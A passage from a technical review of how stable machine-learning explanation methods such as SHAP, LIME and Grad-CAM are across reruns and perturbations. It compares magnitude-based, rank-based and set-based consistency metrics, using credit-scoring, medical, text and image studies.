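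A fixed Euclidean threshold is also unsuitable for explanations with small attributions. If the absolute attributions add up to 0.08, the distance between two runs is at most 0.113, below the threshold of 0.125, even when each run assigns the whole amount to a different feature. With only 25 background rows, up to 24 per cent of comparisons on Diabetes and 32 per cent on ACS Income exceeded the threshold for FT-Transformer, depending on how the rows were chosen. On Give Me Some Credit, none did at any background size. Small attributions are a more likely explanation for this than unusually precise ones, because the leading feature on that dataset was so unstable.

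Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation ignore overall scale, so they might have detected some of these changes. The study doesn't test this, because the only magnitude-based metric it uses to compare whole explanations is Euclidean distance. Its results don't support the broader claim that correlations between attribution values hide changes in the top features. The evidence for that claim comes from constructed cases like the spam filter example, which show that this can happen but not how often.

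The objection to the thresholds doesn't apply to how often the top feature changes between runs, because that rate doesn't depend on how a null model is calibrated. The top feature differs in 43 per cent of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit. The rates on German Credit and Diabetes are low, which suggests that someone who only wants the main reason for a decision can usually rely on a single run for those datasets.

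### Applicant 187

The refused applicant from the introduction, for whom two SHAP runs gave top-3 sets with no feature in common, is number 187 in the German Credit data. FT-Transformer predicts a 94 per cent probability that this applicant is a bad credit risk. The table summarizes five SHAP runs with 100 randomly sampled background rows.

| Feature | Median attribution | Range of attributions | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
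|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Three different features came first in at least one run, so the leading feature differed in seven or eight of the ten pairs. The top-3 sets differed in all ten. Hwang and colleagues define the stable core of an explanation as the features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs. For this applicant, the stable core is empty. Depending on the run, someone who received only one of these explanations might conclude that existing credits were the second most important reason for the refusal or that they hardly mattered.

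This instability is also obvious from the attribution values. The attribution for existing credits ranges from less than half a percentage point to more than eight, and a bank that looked at the ranges would see that a single run was unreliable. However, the Euclidean test would probably not have flagged the applicant. With 16 features, the threshold is about 0.132. Even if two runs had put all six features at opposite ends of their ranges, those differences would produce a distance of 0.138, barely above the threshold. The explanation looks stable here because of the choice of threshold, and a lower one would have caught the problem without using ranks.

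To compare applicants, the study measures how much each one's five rankings disagree, using the average Kendall distance over the ten pairs. It then scores each applicant by how often five random rankings from the Mallows model would disagree at least as much. Applicant 187 is an extreme case, with a score of 0.2 per cent. The median German Credit applicant scores 68 per cent, so the typical explanation is more consistent than most random draws. The median stable core contains three features, the largest number possible, so for at least half of the applicants, three features each appear in the top three in at least four of the five runs. The paper warns that the score depends on the number of features, the number of runs and the choice of q, and that it is not the probability that the explanation is correct.

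### Using more background rows

The most direct way to reduce the noise is to use more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing their number from 100 to 1,600 lowered top-3 churn from 49 to 19 per cent for FT-Transformer. Sixteen times as many rows should reduce the sampling error to about a quarter. Churn fell proportionally less, as expected, because reordering is so common at 100 rows that some reduction in noise has little effect on it. With 1,024 coalitions, the increase in rows would also raise the number of model outputs needed for each explanation from about 100,000 to about 1.6 million. Some intermediate background sizes gave no improvement over smaller ones.

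On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows as the background reduced every exceedance rate to 0 per cent after rounding. This makes sense because the study evaluates up to 256 coalitions on this dataset, enough to cover every coalition of its eight features, so there is no sampling noise from either the background rows or the coalitions.

On German Credit, by contrast, the top-3 sets still differed in about 9 to 13 per cent of comparisons for the two neural networks under three of the four sampling methods, even with all 790 training rows as the background. Every run then has the same background, so the remaining variation probably comes from the choice of coalitions, which still differs between runs with 16 features. Hwang and colleagues did not control this choice with a separate seed, which they list as a limitation. Their German Credit results therefore mix noise from sampling the background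 with noise from sampling coalitions, and a larger background can remove only the first. They also never varied the number of coalitions on a given dataset, so their results don't show whether a bank should use extra computation for more coalitions or more background rows.

In an earlier experiment on hospital data, larger backgrounds also made SHAP attributions more consistent across runs. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and ran SHAP 100 times at each background size. When they increased the background from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the attributions fell by a factor of between 5 and 23, depending on the feature, compared with a theoretical factor of about 10.

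The variance fell by around 90 per cent, but the rankings improved less, and the exact order of the features still changed a lot. Yuan and colleagues ranked the features by their total absolute attribution over all patients, divided each ranking into quarters, and compared which features each quarter contained. The average Jaccard similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A stricter score, which compares the neighbouring features within each quarter, rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

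They also found that the top and bottom quarters were more stable than the two in the middle, and concluded that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important features. Part of this pattern results from how the score is calculated, because a feature can leave the top quarter only by moving down, whereas a feature in a middle quarter can leave in either direction. The rankings describe the model as a whole, so they don't show how stable the top features are for an individual patient.

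### Choosing the background rows more carefully

One can also try to choose more representative rows instead of using more of them. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) introduced compress then explain (CTE), which selects a small set of rows whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full dataset, then runs SHAP as usual. A random sample might include too many borrowers with high incomes, for example. CTE looks for a subset that avoids such imbalances across all the features together. Choosing 128 rows out of 20,000 takes less than a second.

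To test CTE, Baniecki and colleagues compared SHAP values from small background samples with values from a much larger one. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, CTE reduced the average error by 39 per cent compared with random sampling, and the error varied about half as much between repetitions. Across their experiments, CTE typically matched the accuracy of a random sample two to three times its size.

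Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit for the top features. On Give Me Some Credit, CTE reduced the share of pairs in which the leading feature changed from 42.9 to 32.0 per cent, but the share of borrowers for whom at least one run disagreed fell only from 67.7 to 62.0 per cent. On the smaller datasets, CTE did slightly worse than random sampling. The leading feature changed for 20 German Credit applicants with CTE and 16 with random sampling, and for 12 and 9 Diabetes patients respectively. These differences are too small to show that CTE is worse, but they don't suggest an improvement.

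The two sets of results are compatible. Doubling or tripling the effective number of background rows helps, but even 1,600 random rows left 19 per cent churn in the top three features on Give Me Some Credit, so we shouldn't expect CTE to eliminate churn with 100 rows. A bank that adopted CTE would get more accurate attributions with almost no extra computation, but it would still have to check whether the top features were stable.

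### Stable explanations from K-Means

A common alternative is to summarize the background with K-Means, a clustering algorithm that divides the rows into groups and represents each group by its centre. The official SHAP documentation suggests this for larger problems. Clustering tends to produce similar groups each time, so the background changes little between runs. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, K-Means gave very consistent explanations.

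But the paper also compares the explanations with a reference that used the full training set as the background and the same number of coalitions. In many of the configurations tested on Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, the K-Means explanations were farther from this reference than those from the other methods. The paper adds another caveat about the neural networks in this comparison, and the reference itself isn't always an exact Shapley value.

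One likely reason is that a cluster's centre is an average of its members, and the model's output for an average borrower can differ from its average output for real borrowers. Suppose a model raises its estimate sharply after the third missed payment. If a cluster contains nine borrowers with no missed payments and one with five, its centre has half a missed payment. SHAP fills in this value when payment history is absent, so the risky borrower's effect disappears. The same error occurs in every run, so repeating the explanation doesn't reveal it.

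Baniecki and colleagues had already found that clustering often produced less accurate explanations than random sampling. They used k-medoids, which represents each cluster by an actual row instead of an average, so averaging can't be the only problem. In their tests, clustering didn't consistently improve how well the selected rows matched the distribution of the full dataset.

The K-Means results show why churn shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing a sampling method. If only reruns were compared, K-Means would score better than random sampling here on every consistency metric, whether it uses values, ranks or sets. A comparison with a larger background takes more computation, but a bank could do it for a few hundred applicants before choosing a method.

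### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared SHAP rankings for confident predictions (probabilities of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9) with those for uncertain predictions (0.4 to 0.6). The rankings for confident predictions were not reliably more stable. For several model classes on Give Me Some Credit, they varied as much as those for uncertain predictions, or more. Applicant 187's explanation was also unstable, despite a predicted probability of 0.94. A bank that reran SHAP only for borderline applicants could therefore miss unstable explanations. The comparison leaves out FT-Transformer on Diabetes, and the MLP made no confident predictions on that dataset.

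The paper suggests, but doesn't establish, that many features may have similar attributions when a prediction is confident. This is plausible because the total that SHAP divides among the features depends on how far a prediction is from the average, not on how far it is from 0.5. If the average estimated probability of default is 0.07, an estimate of 0.05 is confident, but its attributions add up to only −0.02. Unless large positive and negative attributions cancel out, the gaps between features must be tiny, and a little sampling noise can reorder them. For an estimate of 0.50, the attributions add up to 0.43, which leaves room for much larger gaps.

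## Whether the choice of metric changes which method looks most stable

A bank choosing between two explanation methods may not care that one metric reports 0 per cent instability and another 49 per cent, as long as both rank the same method as more stable. Metrics sometimes do agree on the order. For example, K-Means backgrounds give more consistent attributions than random ones on every kind of consistency metric. Other studies have found reversals, though the disagreement isn't always between magnitude-based and rank-based metrics. In the one comparison below that includes cosine similarity, cosine orders the options much as the rank-based and set-based metrics do, while the plain distances give a different order.

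### Scores that depend on scale

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) scored the same explanations by Euclidean distance and by their top features in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect occurs when many models fit the same data equally well in different ways. To produce such models, they trained neural networks that differed only in their random initial weights and kept those within 5 per cent of the best accuracy. This left 20 models for news articles, 99 for types of dry bean (16 features), 100 for breast cancer (30 features) and 51 for radar signals (34 features).

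They explained each model's predictions with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. For every model, they ranked the ten pairs of methods from most to least alike. Their top-feature metric was the share of the top k features on which two explanations differ, with k = 4 for the beans, 8 for the other tabular datasets and 11 for the news articles.

The clearest reversal was for plain gradients and integrated gradients. They were the second most similar of the ten pairs by Euclidean distance on all three tabular datasets, for every model, but their median rank by top features was tenth, or least similar, on the bean and breast cancer data. The two metrics gave closer results for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked first by distance on the tabular datasets and had a median rank of second by top features on the same two datasets.

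Much of the reversal probably comes from differences in scale. Müller and colleagues computed the gradients of the model's output probabilities, which kept the gradient-based attributions within a bounded range, while SHAP and LIME produced distances above 1 on every dataset. The distance between two lists of small numbers is small even when they rank the features very differently. Integrated gradients also multiply each gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline, so a feature with a steep gradient but a value near the baseline ranks lower. Cosine similarity would have been a fairer test, but the study doesn't include it.

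Scale may also explain why the Euclidean order changed so little between models. For the breast cancer and radar data, the average Kendall correlation between two models' orderings of the ten pairs was 0.94 and 0.95 by Euclidean distance, compared with 0.66 and 0.63 by top features. On the bean data, the two metrics were about equal, at 0.69 and 0.65. These averages leave out correlations that were not statistically significant, which for ten items means those between about −0.51 and 0.51, so the real agreement was probably lower. A consistent order is also not necessarily informative, because if SHAP values are larger than gradients in every model, Euclidean distance will reproduce that difference in each one.

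The same problem affects the comparison of reruns, which used only Euclidean distance. On the bean data with 125 samples, the average distance between reruns was 0.0003 for SmoothGrad, 0.05 for LIME and 0.16 for SHAP. SmoothGrad looks more than a hundred times as stable as LIME, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to smaller attributions.

Müller and colleagues suggest SHAP or LIME to a company that wants its explanations to stay somewhat consistent when it updates a model, although gradient methods showed small Euclidean distances between models on the tabular datasets. The distances don't show which methods are more consistent, because the study divided those for SHAP and LIME by the largest one observed. A distance of 0.3 therefore doesn't represent the same amount of change for SHAP as for plain gradients.

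### Comparing treatments for unbalanced data

The same question arises when a bank compares ways of preparing its training data. Loan records usually contain far fewer defaults than repayments, so developers often rebalance them, for example by dropping some repaid loans or adding synthetic defaults. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, a 2026 preprint of a Monte Carlo study, Kara ranked six treatments for this imbalance using 11 scores. The table shows Kendall's correlation between some of the resulting rankings.

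| Score used to rank the treatments | Agreement with Spearman's order | Agreement with Euclidean order |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's correlation | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| RBO | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Top-5 Jaccard | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Top-10 Jaccard | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.73 | −0.20 |
| L1 distance | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Six treatments form 15 pairs. A correlation of 0.07 means that Spearman's correlation and Euclidean distance rank eight pairs in the same order and seven in opposite orders, about what we would expect from two unrelated rankings. Switching from one score to the other would therefore reverse nearly half of the comparisons between treatments.

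Cosine similarity uses the attribution values, yet it orders nine of the 15 pairs differently from Euclidean distance. It gives the same order as recall at five, which normally means the share of the true top five features that an explanation recovers. So Kara's results divide between the two distances, which change with overall scale, and the other scores, which don't.

The loan example shows how such a division can arise. Suppose one treatment halves every attribution in A and another turns A into B. The Euclidean distance from A is 0.21 for the halved version and 0.032 for B, so B looks much better. Halving doesn't affect cosine similarity or Spearman's correlation, so the halved version scores higher on both. We should see this pattern if the six treatments differ mainly in how much they stretch or shrink the attributions. Such differences in scale are plausible because rebalancing changes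 the predicted probabilities that SHAP divides among the features.

However, there is little direct evidence for this explanation. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared average absolute SHAP values on the German Credit data with and without SMOTE, a method that adds synthetic records of the rarer outcome. The two feature rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and the top features roughly kept their magnitudes, even though SMOTE distorted the predicted probabilities. The comparison covers only one dataset and one type of model, and averages over many applicants can hide changes in individual explanations.

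The rank-based and set-based scores in Kara's study also agree less closely than Kara describes. Their correlations are at least 0.47, but two random orders of six treatments would reach that value about 14 per cent of the time. The lowest correlations come from changing k. Recall at five and recall at seven disagree on the order of four of the 15 pairs of treatments, only one fewer than Euclidean distance and top-7 Jaccard. Even with the same k, top-5 Jaccard and recall at five disagree on one pair.

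None of these correlations account for how far apart the treatments were, so a reversal between two almost equally good treatments counts as much as one between the best and the worst. Some of the disagreement could therefore be harmless, but the near-zero agreement with Euclidean distance would be harmless only if many of the treatments were nearly tied.

### Agreement on average

The best evidence that the choice matters less comes from *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025), which proposes rank-based versions of several standard scores and checks whether they behave like the originals. Its stability metric is Spearman's correlation between two explanations of the same input, one from the explanation method fit to the original training data and the other from the same method fit to a noisy copy. To keep the noisy data realistic,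 the paper replaces some values in each record with values from similar records. The conventional counterpart of this metric is a sensitivity score.

The study covered 100 applicants from each of three credit datasets, with random forests as the models and LIME, SHAP and Anchor as the explanation methods. Anchor finds rules that are enough to fix a prediction, and the study converted these rules into a number for each feature. Across the 300 explanations per dataset, the Spearman correlation between the rank-based stability score and the sensitivity score was −0.70 for the German data, −0.86 for the Taiwanese data and −0.60 for PAKDD2010. Perfect agreement would be −1, because a stable explanation gets a high rank-based score and a low sensitivity score.

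These correlations are strong, but the two scores can still often disagree about which of two explanations is more stable. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, perhaps after rescaling, they would disagree on about 25 per cent of pairs picked at random from the 300 explanations on the German data, 16 per cent on the Taiwanese data and 29 per cent on PAKDD2010.

Pooling the three explanation methods also makes the correlations hard to interpret. In later tests on the same three datasets, which used the rank-based score, SHAP was consistently the most stable method and Anchor was nearly always the least stable. If both scores separated the three methods perfectly, in the same order of stability, but were unrelated within each method, the pooled correlation would still be −0.89, stronger than any of the three reported. The two scores could therefore identify the same method as most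 stable without consistently identifying the same applicants as having unstable explanations.

A bank choosing a method could accept that. But a bank that already uses SHAP and wants to find cases like applicant 187 needs the two scores to agree within SHAP, and the study doesn't report a separate correlation for each method. The pooled figures also don't prove that the two scores rank the methods in the same order, since the later tests rank them only by the new score.

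The comparison also changes what is perturbed. Sensitivity is normally measured by perturbing the input, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues perturb the data used to fit the explanation method. Some of the shortfall from −1 may come from this difference rather than from the switch from values to ranks. A cleaner experiment would calculate both scores on the same paired explanations, as Müller and colleagues did with their metrics.

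### Three scores for image explanations

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar calculate all their scores on the same pairs of original and altered images. Their benchmark covers about 70,000 images from three datasets, four neural networks and five changes to the image: rotation, a sideways shift, more brightness, added noise and JPEG compression. It drops any pair in which the change alters the predicted class. The table gives the average results for ImageNet. The third column shows Spearman's correlation with their rescaling reversed.

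| Method | Structural similarity | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, original scale | Top-100 Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers, ranks first of the four methods on all three scores, and does so on the other two datasets too. Any one of the scores is therefore enough to identify the most stable method.

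The order of the other methods depends on the metric. On all three datasets, LIME is last by structural similarity but second by top-100 Jaccard. By rank correlation, it is third on ImageNet and last on the other two. Integrated gradients always ranks above GradientSHAP, so the order changes only because LIME moves. ImageNet is the safest basis for the comparison because the paper marks some of LIME's results on the other two datasets as estimates.

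LIME's advantage on the Jaccard score is small, at about 13 shared values out of 100 (a Jaccard similarity of 0.072) compared with about 11 (0.060). The advantage may also be an artefact of ties. LIME divides each image into about 100 patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same attribution. A typical patch has around 500 pixels, so the top 100 values will often all come from one patch, and the software selects them arbitrarily from the tied pixels. LIME's score then depends on whether the same patch still ranks highest and on how the software breaks ties.

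Structural similarity and Jaccard similarity normally run from 0 to 1 here, while Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1. To average the three, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replace Spearman's ρ with (ρ + 1)/2, which makes the rank correlations look better than they are. As they note in their supplement, unrelated rankings then score 0.5, whereas unrelated top-100 sets would have a Jaccard similarity of almost 0.

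They nevertheless compare LIME's structural similarity of 0.34 with its rescaled correlation of 0.58 and conclude that LIME preserves the order of features better than their location. On the original scale the correlation is 0.16, so LIME barely preserves the order. The rescaling doesn't change how the methods rank on Spearman's correlation, but it narrows the differences in the combined score. LIME's combined score on ImageNet is 46 per cent of Grad-CAM's with the rescaling and would be 27 per cent without it.

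Part of Grad-CAM's lead may come from its low resolution. The benchmark compares the two maps pixel by pixel and doesn't rotate the second one back when the image has been rotated, so a method that correctly follows the object still scores lower. A coarse map is penalized less because a small displacement changes it less. The paper suggests that Grad-CAM's coarse maps are less affected by local changes to the image.

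Requiring an unchanged prediction is sensible, but it left very little data for some of the changes. On average, noise preserved the prediction in 34.5 per cent of pairs and rotation in 30.9 per cent, while the other three changes preserved it in 1 per cent or less. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives 553 as the smallest number of pairs in any condition, but several ImageNet conditions kept less than 0.1 per cent of 40,000 images, or fewer than 40. Grad-CAM's combined score on ImageNet is 0.72 in the main text but averages 0.81 in the supplement.

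With rotation and noise alone, the combined score still ranks Grad-CAM first and LIME last on every dataset and network. The supplement doesn't separate the three component scores by type of change, so it is unclear whether LIME would still rank second on Jaccard with only rotation and noise.

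## Whether swaps between near-equal features count as inconsistency

In A, the attributions of low savings and loan size differ by only half a percentage point, but a rerun that puts loan size ahead of low savings still changes the ranking. Supporters of magnitude-based metrics object that rank-based metrics treat such a swap as a real change in the explanation and so exaggerate instability.

The objection is strongest against correlations over the whole list, which penalize a swap between neighbours equally wherever it occurs. But an applicant shown A's top three features in no particular order would notice only one such swap, the one between third and fourth place, which replaces loan size with loan duration. Top-3 Jaccard distance also changes only for that swap. Set-based metrics therefore do not penalize most harmless swaps, and the remaining dispute is about near-equal features on either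 side of the cut-off.

### Nine scores for text explanations

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) make the charge of oversensitivity most directly in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. They used LIME to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a small language model, on tweets from a gender-bias dataset (11 words on average) and descriptions of medical symptoms (29 words on average). They replaced some of the words with similar ones, kept only replacements that left the predicted class unchanged, and compared the explanations before and after.

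An explanation counted as changed if its similarity to the original fell below a threshold of 30, 40, 50 or 60 per cent. The table shows the percentage of changed explanations at the 50 per cent threshold. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves. The weighted scores also take the attributions into account. The scores in the last two columns give partial credit for synonyms.

| Score | Tweets | Symptoms | Tweets, synonym credit | Symptoms, synonym credit |
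|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100 | 100 | 86 | 96 |
| Jaccard | 88 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| Spearman's footrule | 83 | 92 | 2 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 29 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Kendall", weighted | 74 | 72 | not tested | not tested |
| Footrule, weighted | 43 | 60 | not tested | not tested |
| Jaccard, weighted | 0 | 2 | not tested | not tested |

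Depending on the score, LIME looks either almost completely stable or completely unstable. Burger and colleagues conclude that several of the scores are too sensitive and that their Kendall score is useless for this purpose. Each score had its own altered texts, with replacements chosen to lower that particular score, so the table doesn't compare the nine scores on the same pairs of explanations.

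### What the Kendall score counted

The paper's text defines Kendall's distance in the usual way, as the number of pairwise inversions, but the printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words, which is a much harsher measure. Over the whole list, it is equivalent to the rank agreement of Krishna and colleagues, which drops to 0 when "short time in the job" moves from last place in A to first. Kendall's correlation as usually defined would still be 0.33, because ten of the 15 pairs of features keep their order.

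*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) contains nearly the same formula, so a one-off misprint is unlikely. The 100 per cent in the table is therefore evidence against requiring every word to keep its exact position, but it doesn't show how Kendall's correlation would have performed.

### What the RBO scores reveal

With p = 0.5, RBO gives half the total weight to the first place. The score is at most 0.5 if the leading word changes and at least about 0.69 if it stays the same, even if the explanations share no other word. A threshold of 60 per cent therefore separates explanations with a new leading word from the rest. At that threshold, Burger and colleagues found changes in 40 per cent of the tweets and 24 per cent of the symptom descriptions, the same figures as at 50 per cent.

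So a different word came first in a substantial minority of texts. Swaps far down the list can't explain this, but the old and new top words may have had nearly equal attributions. The replacements were meant to lower the score, so this rate isn't typical of everyday edits.

The low figures for p = 0.9 don't show that the explanations were stable. With the 2024 paper's version of RBO, which includes the closing term discussed earlier, completely reversing an 11-word explanation still gives a score of 0.48 when p = 0.9, compared with 0.01 when p = 0.5. Unless some words also disappear from the list, the score therefore falls below 50 per cent at p = 0.9 only when the order is almost completely reversed. A fixed threshold of 50 per cent means something different for every score, and the unequal thresholds of Hwang and colleagues have the same problem.

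### Words with the same meaning

In one symptom description, the replacements included "puked" for "vomit". The table shows the four words with the largest attributions before and after.

| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn (1.77) | heartburn (2.16) |
| 2 | eat (0.59) | choking (0.35) |
| 3 | vomit (0.35) | puked (0.34) |
| 4 | choking (0.26) | eat (0.33) |

"Puked" replaces "vomit" and receives almost exactly the same attribution, but a strict comparison counts one word as lost and another as new. This is clearly an error for anyone who wants to know what the model responded to. Burger and colleagues correct this by matching each replaced word with its replacement and giving partial credit based on how similar the two words are. For example, Jaccard similarity normally adds 1 for each shared word, and their version also adds a number between 0 and 1 for each matched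 pair.

The credit almost eliminates the changes measured by Jaccard and the footrule. For Jaccard, this is unsurprising. If an explanation covers every word of an 11-word text, replacing four words leaves seven shared words out of 15, a similarity of 0.47, even if LIME is perfectly stable. Without the credit, Jaccard partly measured the edits to the text. The credit may be too high, because it comes from word vectors, which represent words by the contexts they appear in, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts.

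However, synonyms don't explain the changes at the top of the ranking. With p = 0.5, the RBO figures stay at 40 and 24 per cent after the correction, so few of the new leading words can have been synonyms of the old ones. Synonyms also don't explain why "eat" and "choking" change places in the example. "Eat" began with more than twice the attribution of "choking" and lost 44 per cent of its own, a change that a value score would also detect.

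LIME's sampling noise could have caused part of such a change. The 2024 paper warns that this noise can be large enough for what it calls "natural variation" to affect Jaccard scores. Rerunning LIME on the unaltered texts and scoring the results the same way would show how much of each figure comes from sampling rather than from the new words.

### Top pixels that move slightly

Image explanations have a similar problem, because a pixel has little meaning by itself. If the most important pixels all shift by one place, the heat map looks the same, but the top-k sets may hardly overlap. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (*Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, 2024) therefore count a top pixel as matched if it lies close to a top pixel in the other explanation.

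Let S and T be the top-k sets before and after a change to the image. Around each pixel in S, draw a square that extends w pixels in every direction, and let N(S) be the area covered by all these squares. The new score is

|N(S) ∩ T| / k,

the share of the new top pixels that lie within the squares around the old ones. A second version draws the squares around the new pixels instead. With w = 0, both are the ordinary top-k overlap.

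In one flower photograph, the ordinary overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14 after an attack on the explanation. Allowing a one-pixel shift raised it to 0.25 or 0.37, depending on the version, and a two-pixel shift raised it to 0.40 or 0.62. On MNIST, the average overlap for integrated gradients rose from about 40 per cent to more than 90 per cent when Kamath and colleagues allowed a one-pixel shift.

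The new score can never be lower than the old one, so an increase doesn't prove that the old score was wrong. Larger squares also produce more matches by chance. If the top 100 pixels of a 784-pixel MNIST image were scattered at random, the ordinary overlap would average 13 per cent, and the overlap allowing a one-pixel shift would average about 68 per cent. After the same correction for chance as before, the MNIST result still rises from about 0.3 to about 0.7, so most of the displaced pixels had moved only slightly.

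The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. After random noise, the overlap for integrated gradients was 0.26 by the ordinary score and 0.71 when Kamath and colleagues allowed a shift of three pixels. A square that extends three pixels each way contains 49 pixels, so the squares around 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would cover about 62 per cent of a standard 224 by 224 image. Corrected for chance, the two scores are 0.25 and 0.24, so the improvement disappears. This correction is probably too strict, because top pixels tend to cluster, which makes their squares overlap and cover less of the image. A comparison with shuffled or unrelated heat maps would settle how much of the improvement is due to chance.

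Kamath and colleagues also propose choosing the top pixels differently. Their method picks the pixel with the highest attribution, excludes its neighbours, and repeats with the remaining pixels, which spreads the selection over the image. In the flower photograph, this raised the overlap with a one-pixel shift to about 0.87. Because the method changes the explanation as well as the score, it is more a remedy for unstable explanations than a better way to measure them.

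They support their score with a survey in which 70 per cent of the responses agreed with it and 30 per cent with ordinary top-k overlap. Participants saw the original heat map and an altered one without knowing which was which. A response counted for the new score if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered one. It counted for ordinary overlap only if the participant preferred the original. But someone choosing at random among these four outcomes would support the new score 75 per cent of the time.

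Neither correction applies directly to the loan model, because its columns have no neighbours as pixels do, and low savings is not a synonym for a short time in the job.

### How far down the ranking is reliable

A more general approach is to measure the noise and rank only the features that it cannot easily reorder. Conti and colleagues use their 50 runs per input to estimate a distribution for each feature's attribution, and then measure how far apart the distributions p and q of two features are:

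d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means D apart, it equals (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = D/(2s). If the gap D equals the noise s, then z = 0.5, Φ(z) = 0.69 and the distance is 0.55.

Conti and colleagues call an explanation k-stable if k is the length of the longest list of top features in which every pair is at least a chosen distance apart. They set this distance at 0.9, which for normal distributions requires a gap of about 2.7 times the noise. Two runs would order a pair with that gap differently in roughly 6 per cent of comparisons, by the reversal formula given earlier.

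The definition has a weakness at the cut-off. Suppose the noise in A is half a percentage point. Missed payments and low savings are far apart, but low savings and loan size are only 0.55 apart, so A is 2-stable. This means that missed payments reliably ranks above low savings, but not that low savings reliably comes second, since loan size overtakes it in 24 per cent of runs. A lender who reported two reasons because k = 2 would be reporting an unstable second reason.

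A better test for a list of reasons, given in an appendix, requires every feature in the top-k set to be at least 0.9 away from every feature outside it, and ignores the order inside the set. A passes at k = 1 and fails at k = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Larger sets can be more reliable than smaller ones. In the experiments with LIME on a customer-churn dataset, about 30 per cent of explanations passed at k = 4 and about 60 per cent at k = 6.

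The next table compares k-stability for SHAP and LIME when both explain random forests. It shows the percentage of the 50 inputs for which each method had the higher k.

| Dataset | SHAP higher | LIME higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart disease | 64 | 26 | 10 |
| Mobile phone prices | 84 | 4 | 12 |

On churn and diabetes, SHAP returned the same values in every run, so it was bound to be more stable than LIME. On heart disease, LIME was more stable than SHAP for a quarter of the patients. LIME's k was no higher than a random baseline's for a fifth of the patients, and SHAP's merely equalled the baseline's for 16 per cent. A method that is more stable overall may therefore still rank features unreliably for a particular patient.

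Conti and colleagues show that their distance can be large for two features with the same average attribution if one is much noisier than the other. If the noise differs by a factor of 12, the distance is 0.91 and the pair passes the test, although each run is equally likely to rank either feature higher. Counting how often the runs reverse each pair would avoid this problem without estimating distributions.

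### Testing whether two features differ

A significance test asks whether noise could explain the observed gap. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, apply one to retrained models, but the same calculation works for reruns. For each of M runs, take the difference between the two features' attributions. The test statistic is

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M).

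They treat two features as tied if Z is below 1.96. This cut-off is too low for five runs, the number they suggest for a quick check, because so few runs leave the standard deviation uncertain. Two features with equal average attributions would be counted as different about 12 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The usual correction raises the cut-off to 2.78.

A more serious problem is that a significant difference doesn't make a single run reliable. The test concerns the average over all runs, so enough runs will make even a tiny gap significant. Suppose two features' true attributions differ by one standard deviation of the noise in each. With 25 runs, Z would typically be about 3.5, which clearly passes the test, but each run would still have a 24 per cent chance of reversing the pair.

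Caraker and colleagues blur this distinction. They state that a pair with Z above 1.96 has a reversal rate of at most about 2.5 per cent, apart from a correction. But their formula for the reversal rate is Φ(−Z/√M), which at Z = 1.96 gives 19 per cent with five models and 35 per cent with 25. If a pair passes the test, a bank can trust the order of the averages, but it should report those averages instead of picking one run.

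The formula does fairly well on real data. Caraker and colleagues tested it on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. When the gap was between 0.5 and 1 times the standard deviation of the difference, the formula predicted reversals in 22.7 per cent of models, and they observed 22.9 per cent. For smaller gaps, it predicted 40 per cent, but they observed only 18 per cent. The reversal rates calculated earlier for near-ties may therefore be too high for the closest pairs.

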